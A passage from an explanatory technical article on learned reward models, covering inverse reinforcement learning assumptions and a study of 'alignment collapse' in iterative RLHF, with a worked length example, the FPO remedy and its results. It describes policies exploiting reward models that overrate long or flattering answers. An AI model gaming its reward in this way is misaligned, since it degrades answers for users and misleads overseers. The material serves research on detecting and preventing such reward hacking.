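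They report that new policies trained on these rewards were optimal or nearly optimal in changed environments, while methods that ignored shaping failed. A later method, *f-IRL* (2020), makes the same assumptions about the true reward and the links between states. McKinney and colleagues note that policies retrained on *f-IRL*'s rewards matched the expert.

The assumptions exclude some ordinary tasks, such as HalfCheetah, whose true reward includes a penalty for using force and so depends on the action and not only on the state. In text generation, the restriction to states has little effect because each new state contains the token the policy just chose.

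Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that links between states aren't enough when actions have random effects. In their example, an agent in the middle of three states stays there or moves to either end, each with probability 1/3, and can never leave an end state. All three states are linked, but if the agent has no control over where it goes, we can't tell from its behaviour which end it prefers. A learned reward could overrate one end, and this would matter in a new environment where the agent can choose. Zhang and colleagues propose another condition, based on the transition probabilities, which they expect to hold in most real environments, though nobody can check it when those probabilities are unknown.

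They also prove that the algorithm used to train the policy can affect the learned reward. SAC adds a bonus for varied actions, so if the expert maximised only its return but AIRL trains its policy with SAC, the learned reward includes a term that depends on the training environment. They recommend using PPO to train the policy while learning the reward, then SAC to train the new policy.

### How the policy shapes its own evaluator

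In the relearning test, the reward stays fixed while the new policy trains. But if developers keep refitting the reward model to the policy's answers, the policy also influences its own future reward. Ordinary policy gradients leave out this effect, which Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) work out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*.

A one-dimensional version of one of their experiments shows the problem. Suppose the policy chooses only the length $y$ of its answers, in hundreds of words. The true quality is $U(y)=10e^{-0.3(y-2)^2}$, which peaks at 10 when answers are 200 words long. The reward model can only multiply the length by a weight $w$. After every small policy update, the developer refits $w$ so that the score $wy$ equals the true quality at the current length.

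At 200 words, $w=5$ and the score of 10 equals the true quality. A 300-word answer would score 15 with the same weight, although its true quality is 7.4, so the policy starts writing longer answers. Each refit lowers $w$, but it stays positive, so longer answers still score higher. With a length penalty of $0.1y^2$, the policy settles at about 396 words, where the true quality is 3.1. After every refit, the reward model scored the current answers correctly but wrongly predicted that longer ones would be better.

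To account for the refits, let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model's parameters after refitting to the rollouts of a policy with parameters $\theta$. The policy's objective is then $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, where $J$ is the expected score minus the usual penalty. This reverses the bilevel problem of reward design, because the policy is now in the outer problem and the reward model in the inner one. The gradient has two parts:

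$$\nabla_\theta F=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{standard term}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}$$

Without the penalty, the standard term at 200 words is $w=5$. Writing longer answers would lower the refitted weight at a rate of 2.5, so the steering term is $2\times(-2.5)=-5$. The two terms cancel, so training doesn't push the policy to write more. With the penalty, the policy settles at about 194 words, where the quality is 9.99.

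Gauthier and colleagues call it alignment collapse when ordinary iterated training fails to reach this better solution. The policy keeps moving towards behaviour that the reward model overrates, and by the time a refit corrects one error, the policy may have moved on to another.

Including the steering term works here because the refitted score always equals the true quality, so a policy that raises its future score also improves its answers. More generally, a reward model fitted to numerical labels by least squares, with a free constant and no other penalty, is right on average about the rollouts it was fitted to. Pairwise labels don't guarantee this, because they determine only differences between scores.

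### Testing the remedy

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. The exact term requires inverting the Hessian of the reward model's loss, which is impractical for a large model. For numerical labels, a simpler version adds

$$-\lambda\,(r_\phi-U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi\|^2$$

to each answer's reward, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. This lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. The change is largest for answers whose scores would move most after training on one label. If a confident wrong answer scores 1.3 but is worth 0, and $\lambda\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi\|^2=0.5$, its reward falls to 0.65. A correct answer whose score of 1.0 is accurate keeps its full reward.

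This version needs the true quality $U$, which a developer usually doesn't have for every answer. A second version, called lookahead, uses the last change to the reward model to estimate the error. If the latest refit lowered an answer's score, lookahead treats the answer as overrated and lowers its reward further.

In a simulated task with ten-dimensional actions and a small neural reward model, ordinary refitting fell short of the best behaviour, while the first version of FPO came close to it. But of the two, only FPO used the true quality in the policy's reward. Two simpler remedies also helped. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the collapse, and keeping all the past data instead of the latest 50 samples brought ordinary refitting close to the best behaviour. The second result fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling old and new comparisons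 helps.

The language model experiments used a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. A frozen copy of Llama wrote its own answer and compared the two, and the reward model learned from the result. Another language model then judged the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit false answers.

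| Method compared with ordinary refitting | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO, using the frozen model's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO, lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version used the frozen model's preferences about all eight answers before choosing one, while ordinary refitting used only one preference per step. Some of the first version's lead may come from this extra information. Lookahead didn't have the extra information, but its lead is small. The researchers report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. They trained each policy only once, so the p-value doesn't cover variation between training runs.

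The frozen model gave higher scores to answers to which it assigned higher probability, whether or not they were true. The first version may therefore have done better partly by keeping the policy closer to the original Llama. A comparison with the untrained policy would help test this, but the researchers compared only the trained policies with each other.

### One good policy or a reusable evaluator

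A team that needs only one policy can test that policy directly, keep the best checkpoint and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept that failing the relearning test may not matter then, but they would say the method learns a policy rather than a reward. The same applies to a reward designed only as a training aid.

A team that plans to reuse or publish the reward model needs to test it by training new policies on it. The test should use at least several random seeds, and it is more informative if it also varies the starting model, the algorithm and the length of training. People or a trusted checker should judge the new policies, because the reward model's own score won't reveal overoptimisation. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark isn't a substitute for this test, as Cooper's verifier scored about the same whether or not the policy could exploit it.

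These tests take a lot of compute for language models because each one repeats the policy's training. They also usually start from a model that already writes well, so they skip the early stage of poor performance that may have caused trouble on HalfCheetah. A reward model that passes the test with a strong starting model could still fail with a weaker one.

Auditing requires more than the final reward model. Suppose an early version rewarded flattery and a later refit removed the error. The policy may still flatter users, but an auditor who examined only the final version would find nothing to explain it. To trace the flattery to its cause, the auditor would need every version of the reward model, the labels used to fit each one, and a record of when the policy trained on each version.
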